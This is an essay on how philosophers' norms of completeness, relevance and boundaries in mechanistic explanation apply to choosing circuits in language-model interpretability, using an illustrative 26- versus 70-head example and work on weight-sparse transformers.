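Suppose a researcher has two circuits for the sentence about Anna and Tom. One has 26 heads and recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. The other has the same 26 heads plus 44 more, and recovers 97%. (The smaller circuit's numbers match those of Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the larger circuit is invented.) Experiments can establish these numbers but not which circuit explains the behaviour better, because that depends on how much it matters to leave out components compared with including surplus ones. Philosophers who discuss this question treat completeness and minimality as norms, or standards for what an explanation ought to include.

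When relevance comes in degrees, adding a slightly relevant head to a circuit brings it closer to containing "all" the relevant components but arguably further from containing "only" relevant ones. The two norms could not conflict if relevance were all-or-nothing, because exactly one set would contain all and only the relevant components.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model's logit difference be 3 on every prompt, and let the contributions of its 144 heads add up:

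| Group | Heads | Contribution of each head | Contribution of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 26 | about 0.1 | 2.61 |
| Small | 44 | about 0.007 | 0.30 |
| Tiny | 74 | about 0.001 | 0.09 |

### More details or more relevant details

Critics have taken mechanists to hold that adding detail about a mechanism always improves an explanation. On that view, the researcher should reject both circuits and describe all 144 heads. The critics object that scientists usually leave details out, and that their explanations often seem better as a result.

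Some mechanists have written in ways that invite this reading. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley 2018) quotes Lindley Darden's warning that filler terms can hide the gaps in an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. "Channel" was once such a term in explanations of how neurons fire, because nobody yet knew what the channels were. But according to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Craver denies that he holds the view. He points out that he has long accepted that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

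Craver and David Kaplan gave a fuller reply in 2020, arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation and that a contrast determines which details are relevant. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw explain in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* that the contrast is set by a question of the form "Why P rather than P′?" Someone who asks why a neuron's signal peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher does not need to know everything about the neuron.

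Craver and Kaplan call a mechanism Salmon-complete, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, if it consists of all and only the factors that are relevant to P rather than P′. Other things being equal, a scientific model that describes more of these factors better explains the contrast between P and P′, but adding irrelevant details does not improve the explanation.

This reply works well when most details are irrelevant, but in a dense network it comes close to the view it was meant to replace. If the question is why the logit difference is 3 rather than lower, every head in the table is relevant, including those with tiny effects. The Salmon-complete mechanism then contains all 144 heads, so the 70-head circuit explains more than the 26-head circuit, and the whole model explains more than either.

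One sensible proposal is that a detail improves an explanation only in proportion to its relevance, so the 44 small heads would add a modest amount and the 74 tiny ones very little. The score still never falls when the researcher adds a supporting head. To stop at 26 or 70, the researcher has to decide how much improvement justifies including another head, which the distinction between relevant and irrelevant details does not settle.

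### Letting the question select the details

Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel argued in 2021 that Craver and Kaplan's account needs changing. A neuron's signal can peak at 30 millivolts, but "30 millivolts rather than more" is a way of representing that event, not a further event. If every contrast had its own mechanism, the same neuron would have a different mechanism for every possible comparison. Kohár and Krickel instead keep one mechanism for the phenomenon and use the contrast to select which of the mechanism's features an explanation should mention. On their account, constitutive relevance is necessary but not sufficient for explanatory relevance.

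Krickel and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps, which they describe as an ideal that real research only approximates:

1. Identify the mechanism of the actual phenomenon, P.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce the contrast, P′.
3. Among these, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two mechanisms that all the mechanisms for P′ share.

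The last step removes differences that are specific to one alternative. To explain why a peak is at 30 millivolts rather than higher, a researcher needs the differences common to every higher peak, not the ones that would produce a peak of exactly 35 millivolts.

The procedure can now be applied to "Why 'Anna' rather than 'Tom'?" If each head's contribution can be reversed, so that it favours "Tom" by as much as it favoured "Anna", then reversing a little over half of the large heads is enough to change the answer. The most similar mechanism that produces "Tom" therefore leaves all 44 small heads unchanged, which seems to favour the smaller circuit.

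But the procedure removes the large heads too. No particular large head has to be among those reversed, because reversing the other 25 would also produce "Tom". All the "Tom" mechanisms share only one difference: the heads' total favours "Tom" instead of "Anna", which almost restates the answer. The result might be more informative in a real network. If the large heads all received the name from one earlier head, every ordinary run that ends in "Tom" would include a change in that head's signal. A researcher could still produce "Tom" by altering the later heads directly, so the result depends on whether such interventions count as mechanisms for P′.

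Krickel and colleagues welcome the procedure's ability to give abstract answers. In one of their examples, the question is why a signal passes between two groups of neurons rather than stopping. The proposed answer is that the groups are synchronised, regardless of how many neurons they contain or how long the fibres are. In another, the question is why some people with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits and others do not. Researchers modelled the brain as a network of 90 regions and found that poorer cognitive scores went with a loss of connectivity in the regions that are normally best connected. The evidence is only correlational so far, but Krickel and colleagues argue that a list of every connection in every patient's brain would add nothing relevant to the explanation.

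For a circuit, the comparison prompts and the metric determine the contrast, even if the researcher never writes the question down. The same heads can be central to one question and irrelevant to another:

| Question | Comparison | Metric | Heads that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "Anna" rather than "Tom"? | Sentence with the names swapped | Which name scores higher | Those that carry who sent the message. Both circuits give the right answer |
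| Why a lead of 3 rather than less? | Sentence with the names swapped | Size of the logit difference | All 144, in proportion to their effects |
| Why a name rather than "them"? | Sentence with no names | Score for "Anna" minus score for "them" | Those that signal that a name comes next, even if they do the same for both names |
| Why does the model lead by 3 when the 26 heads alone lead by 2.61? | The 26-head circuit | Size of the logit difference | Only the other 118 |

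In the last row, the small heads account for 0.30 of the missing 0.39, or 77%, and the large heads explain none of it because they are the same on both sides of the comparison. If someone reports only that a circuit explains "the behaviour", readers can't tell which question the explanation answers.

### Whether one could rebuild the behaviour

Another test of completeness is whether the components in an explanation are enough to produce the phenomenon. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, notes that mechanists require an explanation to include all relevant features and leave no gaps in how one stage produces the next, but do not specify how to demonstrate this. He proposes simulating a mathematical model built from the components as the explanation describes them. If the simulation produces the phenomenon, a mechanism with those components, properties and organisation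 could do so too.

Running a circuit alone is a similar test, and by that standard the 70-head circuit is closer to complete. But Baetu's simulation tests the scientist's description, whereas a faithfulness test runs the trained heads themselves, including anything they do that the researcher doesn't understand. A closer counterpart to Baetu's simulation would replace each head with a short program that does only what the researcher says the head does.

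Suppose the 26 trained heads recover 87% but the 26 programs recover only 60%. The explanation is then missing something about heads it already includes. This gap of 27 percentage points is larger than the 10 points that 44 more heads would add, so the researcher would do better to study the 26 heads more closely. Kohár and Krickel make a related distinction between adding parts and describing parts at a lower level. They suggest describing parts only down to the level where someone could most efficiently intervene to produce the phenomenon.

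Even programs that recover everything might work differently from the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations. Explanatory faithfulness can favour either the larger or the smaller circuit, since a larger one may match the outputs better without explaining the steps better.

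### Arguments for leaving components out

Craver allows omissions for practical reasons, but other philosophers argue that an omission can make the explanation itself better. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gave a procedure for deciding what to omit. One starts with a set of true statements about the causes that entails the outcome, then removes or weakens the statements as far as possible while the set still entails it, which leaves only what made a difference to the outcome.

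The contributions of the 26 large heads are almost sufficient for "Anna" to score higher than "Tom". They give "Anna" a lead of 2.61, which entails the outcome only if the other 118 heads together subtract less than 2.61. The researcher can add that condition to the explanation without naming any of those heads. If the outcome is a lead of at least 2.9, the researcher can add that the other heads together contribute at least 0.29. Neither explanation requires a list of the 44 small heads.

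The weakening could continue until the only claim left was that the heads' total favours "Anna". Strevens limits this weakening by requiring cohesion, meaning that the situations an explanation covers must be causally alike. That claim might not be cohesive, because very different combinations of heads could produce a total that favours "Anna". How alike the combinations must be is again a matter of degree.

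In 2013, Levy and Bechtel defended a different kind of omission, arguing that scientists can often explain a mechanism by its pattern of connections while ignoring what the parts are made of. Their example comes from research on network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in cells. In one such pattern, A activates B, and C responds only when A and B are both active. If A is active only briefly, it stops before B has built up, so C does not respond. The pattern therefore filters out brief signals, whichever molecules A, B and C are.

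Wang and colleagues' circuit also has a pattern of this sort, since its 26 heads fall into seven classes. If the 44 small heads all belonged to those classes and kept the same connections between classes, the larger circuit would have the same organisation as the smaller one. If some of them formed an eighth class, or a route that bypassed one of the seven, the larger circuit would add to the explanation even though the heads were small. This test seems more useful than comparing 87% with 97%, although it requires judging whether two heads are similar enough to belong to the same class.

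In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice questioned whether a model explains by sharing features with its target. In a minimal model they discuss, particles hop around a grid according to simple rules. At a large scale, the particles flow much like a real fluid, which has no grid. They argue that the model can explain the flow because physicists can show why the differences between it and the fluid do not matter. A list of heads, whether it has 26 entries or 70, does not show why such differences do not matter. If several language models choose names in the same way with quite different heads, Batterman and Rice would want to know why those differences do not affect the result. Bradley doubts that this is a separate question once each case has been explained.

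There are also practical reasons for some omissions. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, warns that a model of the brain without idealisations may become as complex as the brain itself, which is known as the Bonini paradox. He considers some idealisations indispensable, including combining many factors into one causal variable, as the researcher does by reporting a single total for the small heads.

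### How an omission can add information

Bradley argues that explanations always improve with more information, and that this is why it is sometimes good to omit details. He divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, which states what follows from such events. In one example, Bob coughs and annoys a conductor, who would have been annoyed if anyone had coughed. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a stronger claim than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. So the link should omit Bob, but the base should include him, because "Bob coughed" is more informative than "Someone coughed".

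A link for the smaller circuit might be "If these 26 heads have these activations, 'Anna' leads, whatever the other heads do within their normal range." This link is stronger than one that also specifies the activations of the 44 small heads, because it applies to more states of the network. But a faithfulness test does not establish it, because the researcher tries only certain replacement values for the other heads.

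If the links also differ in what they predict, it may not be possible to rank them by logical strength. The 26-head link might predict a lead of at least 2.5, and the 70-head link a lead of at least 2.8. The 26-head link has a less demanding condition, but the 70-head link makes a more precise prediction, so neither entails the other.

Bradley takes a more extreme view of the base. He holds that adding true information always makes it objectively better, although too much can be unhelpful to a particular listener. Someone objected that an explanation of Socrates' death is no better for mentioning that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. Bradley says it is better, because this fact would resolve the puzzle for someone with strange enough beliefs about hands and poison. By the same reasoning, the base should describe all 144 heads and a good deal else. Few circuit researchers would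 accept this standard, but it shows where Bradley disagrees with Strevens, who considers a detail that makes no difference a defect in the explanation. Bradley thinks such a detail at worst wastes the listener's time.

Bradley also points out that a lower-level description can contain less information than it seems to. "Molecule A hit the glass hard" conveys less about why a heated container cracked than "The water was boiling", which implies that the other molecules were moving fast too. Similarly, describing 10 of the 44 small heads in detail may convey less than stating that the 44 together add 0.30.

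### Putting accuracy and simplicity on one scale

Interpretability researchers have tried to make the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explicit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the virtues philosophers look for in explanations and compare how well different methods respect them. They list three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Circuit researchers usually count entities, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that the count treats simple and complicated entities alike.

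The choice of measure matters for the two circuits. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe what one head does. It takes about another 95 bits to specify which 26 of the 144 heads are in the smaller circuit, or 140 bits to specify which 70 are in the larger one.

| Measure | 26 heads | 70 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 26 | 70 |
| Bits, with a separate description for each head | about 2,700 | about 7,140 |
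| Bits, with one shared description for the 44 small heads | about 2,700 | about 2,900 |

The larger circuit is either more than twice as complex as the smaller one or only 8% more complex, depending on whether the small heads all do the same thing. (Counting only the bits that specify the members would make the whole model simplest, since "every head" needs no list.)

To compare explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi subtract complexity from accuracy:

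$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation, $P(\text{data} \mid E)$ is the probability it gives to the observations, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score.

When complexity is measured in bits, accuracy can be too. Suppose "Anna" and "Tom" are the only candidates, and a researcher uses a circuit's probabilities to encode which name the model outputs. This takes about 0.0056 more bits per prompt with the 26 heads than with the model's own probabilities, and about 0.0003 more with the 70 heads. These differences are the KL divergences, with logarithms to base 2. The larger circuit therefore uses about 0.0053 fewer bits per prompt than the smaller one, which offsets its greater length after about 840,000 prompts with separate descriptions, or about 39,000 with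 a shared description.

This rule is more informative than "keep 90%" because it shows how much each extra head improves the explanation and how much it complicates it. But the answer depends on how many prompts the explanation has to cover. With few prompts the smaller circuit is better, and with enough of them even the tiny heads become worth including. The answer also depends on the language of the descriptions, including whether it has a short term for what the small heads do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

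Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders, the algorithms that extract learned features, partly by how few features are active at once. Some report that judging them by description length instead gave a principled way to decide how many features to extract and avoided the unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend explanations that cover several behaviours with the same parts, which they think circuit research has neglected. This could change the comparison between 26 and 70 heads. If ten tasks use the same 44 minor heads in the same way, a researcher can describe those heads once and use that description in all ten explanations. A component too minor to mention in an account of one task might therefore be worth including in an account of the whole model.

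### Understanding a behaviour and ruling out hidden causes

Explanations serve different purposes, which can require different circuits. A researcher who wants to understand how the model chooses a name needs an explanation that a person can follow and use to predict what happens on new prompts. The 26-head circuit is probably better for this, especially if its heads fall into a few classes. But shortness alone is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

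A safety researcher may instead want to make sure that nothing in the model ever makes it choose the wrong name for a hidden reason. Adding heads in order of average effect is a poor way to do this. Suppose one head lowers the logit difference by 6 on the 1 in 10,000 prompts that contain a certain phrase, and has no effect on other prompts. When the phrase appears, the head changes the logit difference from 3 to −3, so the model chooses the wrong name. But the head's average effect is only −0.0006, about half the size of a tiny head's, so both circuits omit it. A test on 1,000 random prompts would miss the phrase about 90% of the time.

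To exclude such a cause, the researcher needs a limit on what the complement can do on any prompt in a defined range. If the 26 large heads reliably add 2.61 to the lead, "Anna" stays ahead as long as each of the other 118 heads lowers it by less than 0.022. If the 70 heads reliably add 2.91, the limit for each of the remaining 74 is 0.039. The larger circuit therefore allows a looser limit on the complement, but the researcher has to guarantee the behaviour of 44 more heads inside it.

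Compact proofs, a method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising, turn an explanation into a guarantee of this general kind. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and proves a minimum for the model's accuracy over a set of inputs. The aim is to prove the highest minimum with the least computation. Checking every input gives the most accurate result but requires the most computation. A good explanation lets the program take shortcuts. The explanation can leave out a component only if the proof accounts for the largest drop in accuracy that component could cause. As of 2025, nobody knew how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models, partly because the many small interactions that a circuit leaves out lower the minimum that can be proved.

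## Whether a circuit has a boundary apart from our choices

A researcher who wants a readable explanation and one who wants a safety guarantee may draw different circuits from the same network. The boundaries they draw could still approximate a single boundary that exists regardless of their purposes. Some philosophers think that a system's pattern of interactions determines what its parts are. Others think that the boundary depends on the investigator's question. One could also hold that components belong to a circuit to varying degrees, in which case researchers would draw any sharp boundary for convenience.

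### Strong links within groups and weak links between them

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of natural boundaries in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, and parts interact strongly within each group but only weakly across groups. One of his examples is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the temperature varies across the building, differences between cubicles in the same room soon even out, while differences between rooms last much longer. One can therefore predict what happens in a room over a short period without considering the other rooms, and over a long period by considering only their average temperatures.

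A researcher could look for this pattern in a transformer by ablating each head and recording how much every other head's output changes. The table shows invented results for six heads, with A1 and B1 in the first layer, A2 and B2 in the second, and A3 and B3 in the third. Each number is the change in the column head's output when the row head is ablated, as a percentage of the column head's usual variation between prompts. A head cannot affect its own layer or earlier ones, so those entries are zero.

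| Head ablated | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 60 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | – | 70 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 50 | 45 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 65 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The six effects within groups average 55, and the six between groups average less than 2. Any cutoff between 3 and 40 gives the same two groups, and a researcher could find the groups without knowing what either does. If the researcher replaces everything the B heads send to the A heads with its average over many prompts, the A heads should work almost as before, which parallels Simon's point about average temperatures.

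Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, however. If each of the six effects between groups were 30, they would make up 35% of the total. Separating the A heads from the B heads would still be the best way to divide the network in two, but studying one group alone would miss a third of the interactions. Near-decomposability also requires weak links to remain weak when combined. A3 receives effects of 40 and 70 from its own group. If it also received an effect of 1 from each of 200 components elsewhere, all in the same direction, the outside influence would be larger than that of its own group.

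Bechtel (2017), in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, uses a similar idea to say when parts make up a mechanism. He represents a biological system as a network and identifies many mechanisms with modules, which are clusters of densely connected nodes. His main example is the daily clock in mammalian cells. Two genes, *Per* and *Cry*, produce proteins that return to the cell's nucleus and block their own production, so their levels rise and fall.

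The same clock also shows the limits of this approach. Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, describe how researchers looking for a molecule to counteract one of the clock's proteins found SIRT1, which they already knew from its role in metabolism. A later genetic screen found many other genes that alter the clock and also have other jobs in the cell. Levy and Bechtel conclude that modules typically have more links inside than outside but no clear edges. If so, a cluster in a cell can be real even if the facts about the cell don't settle exactly where it ends.

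A module can also differ from a circuit. Near-decomposability concerns how components affect one another, whereas a circuit is a set of components that produces a certain behaviour. If the model used both A3 and B3 to choose between "Anna" and "Tom", the circuit for that task would span both groups. If it used the A heads to copy names in one task and list items in another, two circuits would share a module. Researchers could therefore use an interaction matrix to find the network's natural units and still not know which of them explain the behaviour.

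### Boundaries that depend on the question

In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), Craver argued that deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type, partly and unavoidably involves human perspectives. He was responding to philosophers who hoped to use mechanisms to classify things objectively, for instance by grouping psychiatric disorders according to what produces them. If our interests help determine where the mechanisms begin and end, they also influence the classification.

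A circuit's boundary depends partly on which behaviour we choose to explain. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that a mechanism and its components are well defined only relative to some behaviour, and that people have to pick out that behaviour. For a language model, they do so by choosing the prompts, the comparison and the metric.

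But this does not make the boundary arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen the prompts, the metric and the replacement activations, the effect of ablating a head is fixed and has to be measured, just as the distance from London is fixed once one has chosen a city.

Boundaries can also move because the system changes, even when the researcher's question stays the same. *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* recommends dividing a system into functional parts relative to its behavioural and physiological circumstances. Levy and Bechtel give an example from yeast. Researchers tested 418 genes and found 1,905 interactions under normal conditions and 2,297 after adding a chemical that damages DNA. Most interactions appeared under only one of the conditions, so the yeast apparently assembles different mechanisms as it needs them. In a language model, an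 attention head may likewise respond to another head only on certain prompts, so a boundary that varies between sets of prompts could reflect a real change in how the network operates.

Bechtel raised a more serious difficulty in a 2015 paper on whether mechanistic explanation is compatible with scale-free systems. A network is scale-free if its nodes have no typical number of connections. Most have few, some have many, and a handful have a great many, with no break between these groups. Processes can also lack a natural scale in time. Levy and Bechtel report that a single electrical spike can affect a neuron's readiness to fire again for minutes, though textbooks describe the spike as a brief event after which the cell returns to rest. Researchers nevertheless assume a time frame and ignore these longer effects.

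Bechtel answered that scientists posit bounded mechanisms as idealisations, which can be productive even if nothing in nature has exactly those boundaries. Levy and Bechtel add that an account with such boundaries is only approximate, and that researchers extend the boundaries when the errors become important. Circuit researchers do much the same when they lower a cutoff because a circuit is not faithful enough. On this view, a boundary can be better or worse for a purpose without being the correct one.

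Fixing the question therefore determines how the components rank by effect, but not where to put the cutoff if the ranking has no break. Those who say that boundaries depend on the question are right about the ranking, but in such cases they also need a further criterion, such as a tolerance for error, to decide which components belong to the circuit.

### Quarter-neurons

Before ranking parts, a researcher has to divide the system into parts. Franklin-Hall argues that philosophers of mechanism have not said what makes one division better than another. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters (signalling chemicals) from one end when it receives them at the other. The standard explanation describes channels in the cell's membrane that open in turn and let charged particles through. One could instead cut the neuron crosswise into four chunks and say that each chunk changes the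 state of the next, until the fourth releases the chemicals. This account is true and describes organised parts that act on one another, but it explains very little.

She then checks whether Craver's requirements for components exclude the quarter-neurons:

- *Several independent methods can detect the part.* Ordinary instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron as well as those of a channel.
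- *Changing the part changes other things.* Altering one chunk alters the next.
- *The part exists under normal conditions.* Every healthy neuron has four quarters.
- *The part has a stable set of properties.* A chunk's ability to pass on the signal is as stable as the neuron's ability to respond.
- *The part passes the mutual manipulability test.* Changing a chunk can change what the neuron releases, and stimulating the neuron changes every chunk.

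Requiring the *most* stable parts would not help, because it would favour the basic particles of physics over proteins, which fall apart outside a narrow range of conditions. Franklin-Hall objects that simply accepting the parts scientists use would describe their practice without explaining why their divisions are good.

The same trick works on GPT-2 small if we divide its 12 layers into four blocks of three and say that each block changes the residual stream and passes it to the next. Every block responds to the prompt and affects the answer, and a circuit consisting of all four is perfectly faithful. This circuit would pass all the usual tests, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses "Anna".

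Simon's criterion of near-decomposability offers a partial reply, because it can assess groups of units but does not provide the units. It rules out a quarter-neuron as a natural group, since the material on either side of a cut through a neuron interacts as strongly across the cut as it does elsewhere. The blocks of layers fail for a similar reason, because the later blocks get all their information about the prompt from the earlier ones. But to calculate the interactions within a block, a researcher must first divide it into smaller units, such as heads or neurons. With other units, such as directions in the residual stream, the interaction matrix would be different and might support different groups.

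Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, a researcher can check whether the rest of the population still carries it without that neuron. They also recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions. Earlier studies found that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent over training and across model sizes even when its components change. This consistency is a reason to prefer some divisions to others, although it may favour describing a circuit by the roles its components play rather than by a fixed list of members.

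### Membership in degrees

If effects run from large to negligible without a break, it may be a mistake to expect an exact boundary. Many ordinary words, such as "heap", lack one too. A million grains of sand can make a heap and three do not, but no particular grain makes the difference. A similar argument applies to circuits. In the earlier example with ten large heads and 134 small ones, removing one small head takes away less than 0.1% of the logit difference, which seems too little to spoil an explanation. Removing all 134 takes away about 12%, which might be enough to spoil it.

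Vague words are still useful because they have clear cases. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (the tenth head in the tenth layer, since researchers number both from zero) is one of the three name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. Suppose that every reasonable cutoff is between 0.01 and 0.1, and that ablating this head lowers the logit difference by 0.4. It is then simply true that the head is in the circuit, because its effect exceeds every reasonable cutoff. A head with an effect of 0.003 is outside the circuit on all of these cutoffs, and one with an effect of 0.04 is a borderline case. The claim that the circuit has 26 heads, however, is true only for some cutoffs.

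The range of reasonable cutoffs is itself vague, since nothing special happens at 0.01 or 0.1. This vagueness hardly affects whether head 9.9 counts as part of the circuit, because its effect is four times the upper limit.

The comparison with vague words such as "tall" is also imperfect. Height is a single scale, so any two people can be ranked by it. Components differ in effect size, selectivity and stability, and one component may rank higher than another on the first but lower on the others. Membership in a circuit is then more like being athletic, since a sprinter and a weightlifter may both be clearly athletic without either being more athletic than the other.

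Degrees of membership are also easy to confuse with sampling uncertainty and redundancy. If a search selects an edge on 60% of resampled datasets, the edge might have a middling effect or a definite effect that the samples are too small to measure. Only a middling effect would support partial membership. When a search keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, neither edge is a borderline case, because each carries the whole signal.

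The three views give the claim about head 9.9 different meanings, so different evidence would refute it:

| View of boundaries | Meaning of "head 9.9 is in the circuit" | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has them | The head belongs to a tightly connected group that produces the behaviour | Its strongest interactions are with components outside the group |
| They depend on the question | The head's effect exceeds a stated cutoff for stated prompts, metric and replacement activations | Its effect under those conditions is below the cutoff |
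| Membership has degrees | The head is a clear case, included on any reasonable cutoff | Some reasonable cutoff excludes it |

Head 9.9 could satisfy all three. The views differ more about a head with an effect of 0.04. Someone who thinks the network has a boundary would look for more evidence about whether the head is inside it, while someone who thinks membership has degrees would regard the head's effect, measured under stated conditions, as the full answer.

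### Networks trained to have few connections

The room for borderline cases depends on the network, and researchers can train networks that leave less of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

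The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their components were very small: single neurons, single channels within attention heads, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was a nonzero weight between two of these. For each task, they learned masks that either kept a component or froze it at its average activation over the training data, and took the smallest circuit that achieved a target loss, usually 0.15. (If this is the standard cross-entropy loss, it corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.)

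Researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. At any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

The difference held across target losses, so it does not depend on a single cutoff. It is good evidence that networks of similar ability can differ in how far they concentrate a behaviour in a few components. But the comparison depends on the choice of units. A dense model may have compact circuits made up of directions that cut across its neurons and channels, and this method would miss them.

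The smallest circuits are easy to follow. The circuit that closes a quoted string, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Even this circuit is not isolated from the rest of the network. Of the 41 edges on its two neurons and two attention channels, 32 play no part in the task. A circuit for counting nested brackets is less self-contained. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers' description omits another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 more. The researchers chose these examples partly because they looked simple. On more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also did other work.

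Sparsity did not remove the need for a cutoff either. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so the target loss of 0.15 was their choice. The pruning also left some nodes with negligible effects, which they removed by hand. Less depends on these choices in a sparse network, because a missing connection has exactly zero direct effect, whereas a dense network has a small weight there that a researcher must decide whether to ignore.

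Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the models wider improved the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

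*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* examined single weights in four models: a weight-sparse transformer trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. But the paper notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. So knowing what a weight does is not enough to assign it to one circuit. The evidence on whole circuits is also mixed. Wu and colleagues found that sparse training did not clearly make circuits more specific to their tasks.

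### From sparse models to dense ones

A clear boundary in a sparse model does not show that a dense model has one. The researchers limited the sparse model to a small number of connections. Without that limit, a dense model can give the same answers by combining thousands of small contributions, and nothing in its training favours separating them.

According to one hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network by packing many of its concepts into the same neurons. If so, the dense network's circuits could have fairly clear boundaries that are visible only in the right units. Gao and colleagues looked for a connection between the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark.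 When they changed it from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These experiments show that the dense model has a direction that influences its choice of quotation mark and corresponds to a channel in the sparse model, but not that the rest of the dense model contributes little to that choice, which a boundary would require. The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges to make such translations work, and they call the results preliminary.

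Their bracket-counting circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore count brackets in a similar way, but they could do so with many more components and no clear edge. To find out whether there is an edge, a researcher would have to measure the interactions inside a dense model and check whether the components that count brackets affect one another much more than they affect, or depend on, the rest of the model.
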